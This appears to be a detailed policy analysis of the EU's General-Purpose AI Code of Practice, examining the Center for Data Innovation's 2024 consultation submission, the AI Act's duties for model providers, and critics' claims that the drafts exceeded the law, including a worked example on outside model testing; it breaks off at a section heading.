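# The Center for Data Innovation on the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

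## The Code, the Act and the Center

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide to complying with one part of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform many tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, organised their work, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

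The Center for Data Innovation (the Center) is the data-policy arm of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. In September 2024, before any draft of the Code existed, the Center sent the AI Office its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’*, asking for a Code that adds no burdens, deals mainly with observed risks and stays technically feasible. Industry critics later went further, complaining that the Code requires more than the Act does. Whether they are right depends on how much the Act itself requires, which varies a good deal from one duty to the next.

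### What the Act requires of providers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems according to the danger of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets strict rules for high-risk uses, and applies light rules or none to the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they are used. That chapter applies to any provider, meaning a company or body that develops or commissions a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) treats that reach as a burden on the United States in particular, because American firms are the leading suppliers of models to the EU.

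Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four duties:

- It must write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must keep this up to date and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It must give downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on its model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
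- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy has to cover the text and data mining opt-out. Under Article 4 of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The provider must detect such reservations and respect them.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

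Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The word "foreseeable" matters for the Center's later argument about speculative risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may add models below that threshold.

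Article 55 adds further duties for these models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

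The Act defines some of these duties much more precisely than others. Two annexes list what the documentation must contain, including the number of parameters, the origin of the training data and the energy used, so a code has little to add there. The legislators wrote only one sentence on copyright, and for systemic risk they used terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art", which mean little without further definition.

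The Code supplies that content. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the final text commits a signatory (a provider that has formally agreed to follow the Code) to answering a downstream provider's request for documentation within 14 days. Its web crawlers must obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect, and it must report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 contains these specifics. A critic can call each one an addition to the law, and a defender can reply that "without undue delay" has to mean some number of days. Much of the dispute over the Code is about whether a given measure adds to the law or only specifies what it already requires.

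### The legal status of the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider that signs may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

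Article 53(4) of the Act gives providers that follow harmonised standards a presumption of conformity, as far as those standards cover the duty in question. The authorities must then treat the provider as compliant until they show otherwise. Commentators sometimes say that signing the Code brings the same presumption, but the paragraph only lets providers rely on codes of practice to show compliance, and Article 55 repeats the arrangement for systemic risk. A signatory can therefore follow the Code faithfully and still be found to have broken the Act.

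The Code's opening pages also say that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The law firm Metaverse Law goes a little too far the other way when it warns signatories that adherence is not necessarily evidence of compliance at all. Adherence is evidence, and the Act expressly allows its use, but the Commission and the courts can find it insufficient. On copyright, artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU have the final say.

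The Code matters even to a company that refuses to sign it. The company must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, and Article 53(4) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act contains no separate test of adequacy, so the Code is the obvious standard for comparison. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned them to expect more requests for information.

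The Commission can fine companies that breach these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, it must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but did not specify what that would mean for a company that had not signed it.

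All this gives some force to the worry about a Code that goes beyond the Act, since a measure with no basis in the law could still become the practical standard for everyone. But the Commission can fine a non-signatory only for breaching the Act. If a measure in the Code has no basis in Article 53 or 55, a company that ignores it has broken no rule and can argue this in court. A large provider with its own legal department could realistically do so, but a small one may well find it cheaper to sign.

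### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office held its first consultation on the Code from the end of July to mid-September 2024. It then divided the drafting among four working groups, one each for transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and the internal governance of providers. The AI Office chose outside experts to chair the groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

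| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | First consultation, which the Center answered |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline under Article 56, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of the Commission's enforcement powers |
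| 2 August 2027 | Compliance date for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The Code was drafted quickly for such an important text. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs and vice-chairs drew on consultation responses and a workshop with model providers for the first draft. The working groups discussed it the following week, and participants had until 28 November, two weeks after publication, to send written comments. At that stage the Commission expected to present the final text in May 2025.

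Missing the May deadline carried no automatic penalty. Article 56 allowed the Commission to set common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, and the Code appeared 23 days before that date. The delay left providers about three weeks to study the final wording before their duties began to apply, though the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year.

### The Center and its backers

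The Center says its mission is to promote "pragmatic public policies designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". It has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center*. Its parent, ITIF, is a nonprofit founded in 2006 that calls itself nonpartisan and is open about its leanings. ITIF describes innovation as "almost always a force for good" and holds that regulation should achieve reasonable public-interest goals at the least possible cost. The Center therefore probably leans against a new duty for AI developers when the question is close.

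ITIF runs several such centers, and their work is easy to confuse. For example, Nagrath's commentary on American costs is part of ITIF's Aegis Project, not the Center's work. The Aegis Project opposes foreign measures that it thinks weaken US technology companies.

The Center's staff on AI and European digital policy have included:

- Ayesha Bhatti, whom ITIF's *Ayesha Bhatti* profile describes as head of digital policy for the UK and EU, is a lawyer who previously worked as a data scientist. ITIF lists the September 2024 submission among her publications.
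- Daniel Castro directed the Center at the time of the submission. ITIF (2026) made him its president on 4 May, in succession to its founder, Robert Atkinson.
- Hodan Omaar was the senior policy manager for AI and, according to ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* page, has since left that post.
- Matthew Kilcoyne, a policy analyst on UK and EU digital policy, came from the Open Data Institute and had earlier worked for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, as ITIF's *Matthew Kilcoyne* biography records.

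ITIF, the Center's parent, receives funding from several companies with a direct stake in the Code. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in "the past fiscal year", including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. OpenAI is not named, though one donor is listed only as "Anonymous". The page also lists Universal Music, the Walt Disney Company, NBCUniversal and the Motion Picture Association, whose interests on copyright opt-outs are roughly opposed to those of the model developers. It gives no amounts and does not separate money for the Center from money for the rest of ITIF. It is also undated, so it may not match the donors of 2024. The list does not show that the money shaped the Center's advice. ITIF claims editorial independence, and its published principles would probably have led to similar advice anyway.

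### What the Center argued before 2024

General-purpose AI was a late addition to the Act. The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention it, as Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. In 2022 the French government, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, proposed applying the draft law's rules for high-risk AI to such systems.

The Center held a public discussion of the French proposal on 13 September 2022, with Omaar as moderator. Her announcement, *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Omaar, 2022), set out both positions without choosing between them. Supporters thought the rules were the only way to make later high-risk applications as safe as possible, while opponents expected them to cover many systems not intended for risky uses. The panellists, who were not speaking for the Center, broadly agreed that the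 proposed definition was too wide and too vague, according to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, feared that open-source developers might become legally responsible for whatever others did with their models. Alexandra Belias of DeepMind wanted extra criteria, such as the range of tasks a model can perform.

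Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised EU legislators. The Center soon took a position on the draft AI Act in two pieces by its analyst Patrick Grady, published at the start of 2023. In ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023), a report for the Center, he argued that the draft's definition of AI covered many systems that needed no new regulation. He wanted the law to cover only technologies that pose novel risks, by which he meant machine-learning systems whose workings people cannot interpret.

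The second piece, the Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage* (2023), dealt with generative AI directly. Some legislators wanted to class systems that generate complex text, including ChatGPT, as high-risk. Grady objected that the danger depends on how a system is used. Invented content is harmless in a novel but a problem in a scientific journal, and a rule on the system itself treats both uses alike. He added that the amendment would also cover harmless tools such as the writing assistant Grammarly.

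That argument has an obvious weakness for models that thousands of companies build on. A downstream provider often cannot see how the developer trained the model or what it failed to test, and rules that cover only use do not require the developer to share that information. The legislators chose a position between the two. They gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with documentation duties for all and heavier duties for the most capable, instead of classing every model as high-risk. Grady's case against the high-risk label therefore does not directly apply to Articles 53 and 55.

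The Center continued to criticize European regulation more broadly after the negotiations ended. On 3 September 2024, two weeks before the date of the submission, Bhatti argued that the EU's complex digital rules, including the new Act, were causing major technology companies to delay AI launches in Europe.

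## September 2024: what the Center asked for

Bhatti took the same complaint about complex rules to the AI Office. The Center's response to the consultation is dated 17 September 2024, a day before the deadline, and Bhatti's *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models* summarises it on the Center's website. The drafting process opened on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), so the Center was setting conditions for a Code that nobody had yet written.

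The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the background paper for the consultation, invited respondents to fill in a questionnaire and, optionally, upload one further document on a template. The AI Office had promised to base the first draft of the Code on the responses, and it received almost 430. The Center for Data Innovation's published submission follows the template and makes six recommendations: two on transparency and copyright, two on systemic risk, and two on the Code as a whole.

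### Different disclosure for different audiences

The Center accepted that transparency makes developers more accountable and builds trust. But it argued that downstream providers, regulators and the public need different information, and it wanted the Code to specify what model providers should give each group. It asked the AI Office to identify the minimum information that would meet those needs.

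The Center's example is the model card, a short document that typically covers how the developer trained a model, how the model scored in evaluations, and what risks and limitations the developer knows of. A company building a customer-service chatbot might learn from the card that the model performs badly in some languages, and keep its product out of those markets. The Center thought this level of detail useful for downstream providers but did not want the Code to require it for the general public. It argued that wider disclosure could expose trade secrets, affect competition and raise concerns about dual-use capabilities, which can be used for harm as well as good. It objected in particular to publishing training data, which it called "of little use to the majority of the general public", since most people lack the expertise to judge how the data affects a model's output. SIIA, a software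 trade association, took a similar position on model cards and trade secrets in its response.

The Act already works largely in this way, since Article 53 sets separate duties towards authorities, downstream providers and the public. For example, authorities can see how much computing power the training used and how much energy the model consumes, but the list of information for downstream providers includes neither. Under Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the public summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Article 53 does not oblige a provider to publish the data itself, so the Center's sharpest objection was to a duty that did not exist. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* reports that the template for the summary, which the Commission issued in July 2025, does not require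 details of specific works either.

The Center still had some reason to worry. In September 2024 the AI Office had yet to decide how detailed the summary must be, and other respondents wanted a lot of detail. COMMUNIA, a Brussels association that defends the public domain, asked in its *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) for a weighted list of the main internet domains from which a provider had collected data. It also opposed letting providers cite trade secrets to withhold such information.

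The claim that training data is of little use to the public is weaker, because Recital 107 describes the summary as a tool for people with a legitimate interest in enforcing their rights. *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller 2024) explains who these people might be. An author may need to know whether a developer used her book after she had opted out, and anyone may want a company to correct or delete their personal data. Researchers need the information to replicate results or trace a bias to its source. Someone who has suffered discrimination may need it to bring a claim. Most people will never do any of this, but they can still benefit when others do. Warso and colleagues accept that trade secrets deserve protection, but not that companies can use them as a blanket excuse for withholding information.

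Some developers were also already publishing a good deal. In its *Response to the European AI Office’s Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024), another think tank, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), pointed to OpenAI's public system card for GPT-4o, which describes adversarial testing and the risk thresholds that OpenAI applied. This example suggests that developers can publish much of a model card without great commercial damage. It does not settle what the law should demand, because a company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to leave out.

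The Center also wanted companies along the chain to have "the autonomy to determine what information is useful". It did not say who should decide when a downstream provider asks for information and the developer refuses, which is when a rule is most needed.

### Existing law and the copyright opt-out

The Center next asked the AI Office to take account of sector-specific laws that might already cover the Act's requirements. It feared that companies would otherwise have to prove the same thing twice or obey contradictory rules, and that some would leave the EU market or never enter it. It proposed that the AI Office study existing laws for overlaps and gaps. The advice is sensible, but the Center's only example was copyright law, which applies to every sector. It named no law specific to a sector such as banking or medicine that overlaps with Articles 53 and 55.

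The Center was more definite about copyright. It said the AI Office should announce that the Code "will not impose additional burdens on providers", and that the Code should focus on how providers can comply with the text and data mining opt-out. The Code should emphasise current best practices without mandating "specific technologies or processes", so that providers could adapt as the technology improved or the law changed.

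How much the Center was asking for depends on whether its request is measured against the Copyright Directive or the AI Act. The Directive does not oblige AI developers to write a copyright policy, but Article 53 of the Act does, and no code could remove that obligation. If the Center meant no burdens beyond those in the Act, the request is reasonable, since a voluntary code cannot create copyright duties. Recital 108 gives it some support. Under the recital, the AI Office is to check that a provider has a policy and a summary, without examining the training data work by work, and the enforcement of copyright law is unchanged.

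The AI Office's questionnaire, which COMMUNIA's response reproduces, let respondents choose from a list of elements for a copyright policy. The list included possible additions to the opt-out rule that were unrelated to detecting an opt-out, such as a contact point for rights holders, a complaints procedure and measures to stop a model from producing infringing output. The Center did not discuss any of these in its submission or identify any as an additional burden.

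The Center's request not to mandate technology also has to fit the wording of Article 53, which requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs "including through state of the art technologies". The law therefore expects technical means but does not name them. The choice matters because robots.txt applies to a website and only those who control the site can edit it, so a photographer whose pictures appear in an online newspaper cannot. Other methods attach the reservation to the work itself, so that it stays with the picture wherever someone copies it, but a crawler that reads only robots.txt will miss it.

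If the Code names no method, developers can adopt better ones as they appear, but rights holders do not know which signals crawlers will obey, and developers do not know which ones they must look for. COMMUNIA recommended a small number of standardised identifiers to give both sides more legal certainty. The Center wanted both clarity and flexibility, but on this issue it would have had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

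### Risk categories from international work

For systemic risks, the Center wanted the Code to use internationally agreed categories and tests. It mentioned standards bodies, international organisations and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Companies selling in several countries would then face less duplication. The AI Office, which might struggle to recruit top safety researchers, could also draw on others' work.

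Article 56 of the AI Act already required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, and CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the safety institutes and the OECD were working on common practices at the time. One weakness of the plan is that foreign institutions can change their priorities. The American safety institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and interface's *From Code to Compliance* quotes its mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

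The plan also conflicts with the Center's wish to concentrate on observed harms, a problem the Center did not address. According to Recital 110, international work had already identified a need to watch for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for models that copy themselves, and for loss of human control. If the AI Office had adopted the international list unchanged, all of these risks would have gone into the Code.

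### Actual and speculative risk

The Center asked the AI Office to separate "speculative" risks from observed ones in the Code and to emphasize the latter more. It considered research into future risks essential, but thought providers' obligations should "focus primarily on addressing known and observed risks", which leaves room for some obligations on speculative ones.

There is a good case for this. Safety staff and testing time are limited, so spending them on imaginary dangers leaves less for real ones. Documented harms also give a provider something to measure. If criminals have used a model to write fraudulent messages, the provider can study the cases, add a safeguard and see whether the number of cases falls. If a harm has never happened, neither the provider nor the regulator can easily tell whether a safeguard works, and compliance may mean little more than writing plausible documents.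 The Center warned against a Code that served merely as a "hypothetical framework for forecasting future risks".

However, it gave no example of either an observed or a speculative risk. The AI Office's questionnaire listed possible risks ranging from bias and disinformation to nuclear weapons and loss of control. Most people in 2024 would probably have called bias an observed risk and loss of control a speculative one. Cyberattacks are harder to classify because a model can help an attacker a little or a great deal.

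The Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk in Article 3 to cover "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" and gives neither kind priority. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Code is meant to help its signatories show that they comply with this duty, and it would not do so if it neglected foreseeable harms.

Article 3 also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If one simply multiplies the two, a defect that kills ten people every year counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a disaster that kills 10,000, because the expected toll of each is ten deaths a year. The disaster will usually have no recorded victims until it happens.

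A record of past harm is least informative for the models that Article 55 covers. Systemic risk is defined as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. Recital 114 therefore calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", when the public has not yet used it and there are few harms to observe. Evaluation then is meant to find dangers while the provider can still fix the model or hold it back. This matters most for a provider that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

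Test results do not fit neatly into either of the Center's categories, observed and speculative risks. For example, testers might get an unreleased model to give correct instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. They would have observed the ability, but nobody would have been harmed yet. If the Center would call this an observed risk, its position is much easier to defend, because providers would test widely and need costly safeguards only where the tests found something. Providers would still have to think about harms that have not happened to decide what to test for. If the Center would call the risk speculative, it would emphasize safeguards only after someone had used the instructions.

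The Center could have made a better legal argument. "Reasonably foreseeable" is narrower than "conceivable", and Article 56 requires measures that are proportionate to the risks and account for their "severity and probability". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise finds that the Act's controls rest on both precaution and proportionality. The Center could have asked the drafters to require evidence for each risk on the list, such as a test result or a credible account of how the harm would occur, and to scale the duties accordingly. This would have addressed much of its concern without relying on a distinction that the Act does not make. People would still disagree about particular risks, because nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of harm with much confidence.

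### Innovation first, in small steps

The Center also wanted the AI Office to state that the Code's "core focus" was to promote AI innovation and adoption. It argued that regulators needed one stable purpose to guide them on questions they could not yet answer, because technology and policy were changing so fast.

The Act has several purposes, although a single one would make decisions easier. In the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 1 combines the uptake of trustworthy AI and support for innovation with "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 56 adds that codes should take due account of the interests of all parties, including "affected persons". If a safeguard delayed a product, drafters who followed the Center's rule would have a reason to drop the safeguard, whereas under the Act they should weigh the delay against the protection.

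The Center's last recommendation was to develop the Code as software companies develop a "minimum viable product", a basic version with only the essential functions that they improve as users respond. The AI Office would begin with obligations that developers could already meet, judged by current industry practice, and refine the Code over time. The Center warned that trying to satisfy everyone who answered the consultation could lead to unrealistic demands, which would only cause frustration and non-compliance.

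Feasibility is a serious concern because the field's methods are so new. Requiring companies to test for a danger achieves little if no reliable test exists. Article 56 also provides for codes to be reviewed and adapted, so gradual development is compatible with the Act. But unlike a software company choosing which functions to launch first, the Code's drafters could not choose which duties applied first, because those in Articles 53 and 55 were due to apply in August 2025 whatever the Code contained. A minimal Code would have left providers to work out the missing parts themselves, with less of the certainty that the Center wanted for them.

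It is also unclear whose abilities should set the standard. Article 55 requires evaluation tools "reflecting the state of the art", which suggests the best methods available. The Center referred to obligations "currently attainable by industry stakeholders". This standard is close to Article 55's if the Center meant the leading developers, but lower if it meant most companies, in which case the Code would largely have confirmed what they were already doing.

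### What the submission leaves out

The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* follows the AI Office's template, which has a section for each working group. The Center wrote "N/A" under risk mitigation and internal governance. Those two subjects, which include cybersecurity and incident reporting, make up much of Article 55. The AI Office welcomed partial replies, and readers cannot infer from the "N/A" entries whether the Center supported or opposed specific measures in these areas.

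CEPIC (2024), a picture industry association, reported from the AI Office's initial results that about 90% of respondents supported data governance and trustworthy model design as ways to reduce risk. Respondents also broadly agreed on internal governance, including a risk management framework covering a model's whole life.

For each objective, the template had columns for a measure, a key performance indicator and a justification. The Center filled in its objectives and wrote "See free format text below" in the other columns. There it gave its reasons, but it proposed no indicator and little that the drafters could have copied into a code. It could have suggested measuring the share of opt-outs that a provider's crawler detects. Under Article 56, codes should contain performance indicators "as appropriate", so the drafters had to look elsewhere for them.

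CIPL responded a day after the Center and shared much of its outlook. It did not want a prescriptive Code, and it cautioned against categories of risk as broad as "society as a whole". It too was selective, answering only the questions on systemic risk and leaving the agree-or-disagree tables blank, explaining that the right answers depended on context. But it did comment on mitigation and governance, recommending strong data governance, guardrails on deployed models and "unlearning", a set of techniques for removing harmful capabilities from a trained model. It also suggested an ethics council to oversee evaluations, and minimum technical standards for all providers, however small or new.

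CIPL asked the AI Office to specify the actual harms it wanted to cover, and gave harassment and extremism as examples. But it accepted that providers should take measures against "potential foreseeable risks" where feasible, which is closer to the Act's definition than the Center's division between observed and speculative risk.

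## November 2024 to May 2025: the drafts and the claim that they exceeded the Act

Searches turned up no blog post, filing or press statement by the Center on any of the three drafts, so the criticism below comes from others. Readers can still judge the drafts against the Center's September 2024 submission.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 36 pages and 22 measures, many followed by questions from the chairs. It drew 354 responses, and the second draft drew 336. In March 2025 the experts finished the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which grouped the measures under 18 commitments. Two applied to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the other 16 only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice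 published* (2025) called the latter a small number of companies.

Parts of the third draft were close to what the Center had wanted. A new documentation form marked each item as meant for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities, and the authorities had to state a legal basis and purpose when requesting their items. The Center had asked for items to be sorted by audience, but Article 53 already suggested this, so the drafters may not have been following its advice. The chairs also wrote that they would want other providers to adopt any less burdensome method that a provider could show achieved equal or better safety.

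The Center wanted obligations to focus on observed harms, but the principles at the front of the first and third drafts called for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm". The third draft singled out four systemic risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It put discrimination, invasions of privacy and child sexual abuse material, all of which have many documented victims, on a second list "for potential consideration".

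### Critics who found new obligations

The complaint that the drafters were exceeding the Act began with the first draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for large technology companies, made it in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog. CCIA objected that the draft revived measures that legislators had "explicitly rejected" while negotiating the Act, including compulsory assessment by third parties. It said legislators had wanted providers to decide whether and when to involve third parties. It added that very few third parties could do the work in time, and that model developers made up only 4% of the roughly 1,000 participants in the drafting.

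Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce argued in December that the draft's requirements on disclosure, publication and outside testing went beyond the Act. They feared that the AI Office would hold sensitive information without robust security. They also thought the draft departed from the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, which the EU had agreed to, and urged American policymakers to raise the matter with their European counterparts.

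Some people outside industry lobbying reached the same conclusion. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a general overview, that the first draft specified the Act's obligations but also introduced new ones. Bologa (2025), in *Navigating Europe’s AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out*, expected the second draft to create more confusion and thought its new mandates might stifle innovation.

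The Center for Data Innovation's submission had raised many of the same concerns, including trade secrets, international alignment and the danger of trying to please everyone consulted. But the Center wrote it before there was a draft to criticize. The submission asked for only the "necessary" obligations, so that companies could choose to exceed them, and did not mention outside evaluators. Unlike CCIA and the Chamber, the Center did not object to lighter rules for small companies.

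CCIA's account of the negotiations is unreliable on small companies. It said that legislators had rejected differentiated treatment for smaller providers, but Article 56 requires a code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect "differences in size and capacity" among participants. The first draft repeated that wording almost exactly. CCIA may still be right that legislators rejected third-party assessment, but it did not explain when or how they did so.

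The best evidence for the critics is that the chairs who drafted the code indicated, in notes to the third draft, that at least two parts of the second had gone too far. They explained that they had deleted a measure on documenting how many businesses and individuals used a model, because the Act did not require it. The second draft had also committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, a change the chairs made "to better align with the AI Act".

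In the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, CCIA argued that improvement between drafts was irrelevant and that the Act was the only benchmark. It listed measures that it said had "no legal basis in the AI Act", but some of its objections were weak. It objected to new requirements for models still in development because many never reach the market, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. CCIA had a stronger case on models that a company never sells, because the Act's duties apply when a model is placed on the market. The third draft asked signatories to "consider" telling the AI Office about some powerful models they used only internally. That request has little basis in the Act, but it imposed little burden because signatories only had to consider it.

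CCIA also argued that if the Code demanded more than the Act, signatories would be worse off than companies that declined to sign, and few would want to join. This is a good reason for drafters to stay close to the law.

### The constitutional argument

The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more systematic case in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2025. He argued that the Code exists to clarify the Act's obligations, so adding requirements, even reasonable ones, bypasses the Parliament and the Council.

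Ebers reasoned that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it through an implementing act, a measure for carrying out existing legislation. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that implementing acts may not amend or supplement the law they implement. If the third draft contained new obligations, the Commission would therefore exceed its powers by approving it.

The first step of Ebers's argument is weak. Approval by implementing act would give a code general validity, but Article 53 does not make approval a condition for relying on a code. Ebers also wrongly assumed that an approved Code would bring a presumption of conformity. His argument would be very strong against a Code that the Commission tried to extend to the whole industry, but it is weaker against one that applies only to the companies that sign it.

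Ebers also objected to the drafting procedure, a complaint that goes well beyond anything in the Center's submission. A 2012 regulation sets rules for how European standards bodies operate, whereas the drafting of the Code rested on Article 56 alone, which says little about method. In his view, the result was a rushed exercise led by academics, many without legal training or experience of standardisation, with no input from the Parliament and no oversight by member states.

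The last part is overstated. The chairs listed meetings with members of the Parliament and with national representatives on the AI Board, through which member states help supervise the Act. The Board also helps judge whether a code is adequate. His complaint about haste is harder to rebut, because the chairs admitted in the first draft that they had "insufficient time to produce detailed proposals".

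### A worked example: testing by outsiders

Ebers gave three examples of how the drafts exceeded the Act. Two concerned copyright, and the third was the use of outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, which CCIA and the Chamber had also criticized. Because all the main critics raised this measure, it is a good test of their claim.

| Text | Testing before release | Conditions and exceptions |
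|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | The provider must "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing | Does not specify who carries out the tests |
| Recital 114 | Adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" | Mentions both kinds without ranking them |
| First draft | Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | The general commitment applies "as appropriate", especially to severe risks |
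| Third draft | Independent outsiders assess every systemic risk that the signatory has identified | Starts in November 2025; exempts models derived from, or as safe as, certain existing ones; allows for a failed search |
| Final Code | Independent outsiders carry out model evaluations, in addition to the signatory's own | Exempts models as safe as certain existing ones; allows for a failed search |

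The drafters asked readers of the first draft when outside assessment before release was appropriate, when it might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how to allow for an evaluation industry that was still immature. CCIA called the requirement mandatory while the drafters were still asking how far it should extend.

The third draft was much more definite. A signatory could skip outside assessment if its new model was at least as safe as one already on the market. The older model had to have no known serious flaws, and the signatory had to know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model could not score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities or have additional abilities, such as processing a new type of data. A company releasing a cheaper version of its existing model might well qualify, but a company releasing the most capable model yet would not,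 even though an independent check is most useful for such a model.

Even that company only had to make its best efforts to find an assessor, for instance by publishing a call for at least two weeks, and it could turn away candidates who lacked expertise or would not protect confidential information. If nobody suitable remained, it could still release the model, provided it took the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The chairs had also delayed the start until November 2025 because they had heard that there were too few qualified evaluators. The Center had wanted obligations that companies could already meet, and these provisions partly achieve that. Ebers described the commitment without mentioning any of the exceptions.

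Ebers also misdescribed recital 114, which names independent external testing as one of two ways to do the work. He said that the recital and Article 55 call only for adversarial testing, not for independent external assessment. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own, so this wording does not make external testing compulsory. However, it undermines CCIA's claim that the measure had no legal basis at all.

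Whether the measure added a duty or specified an existing one depends on the words "as appropriate". Suppose a provider's own staff thoroughly test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, document the results and fix the problems they find. If "as appropriate" lets the provider choose the testers, the provider has met Article 55's requirements, and a code that also requires outside testers adds a duty. A deadline for incident reports, by contrast, only specifies the time allowed by "without undue delay".

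The other reading is that what is appropriate depends on the circumstances, whatever the provider prefers. The team that built a model may overlook the same problems when testing it and usually wants it released, so internal tests may not be enough for the gravest risks. Someone then has to specify when outside testing is needed, and under Article 56 codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing systemic risk. The exceptions in the third draft look like an attempt to specify this.

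The second reading is plausible for testing, but it does not cover everything in the third draft. The recital refers to testing a model, whereas the draft called for outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", which could extend to judging how likely and how severe a harm would be. On this point the critics had a good case that the drafters had gone beyond the Act. The final Code calls only for outside model evaluations, which is closer to the recital. It still makes outside testing the normal course for the most advanced models, so signatories have less choice than they have under the Act, whose preamble merely mentions such testing as a possibility.

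### Critics who wanted more

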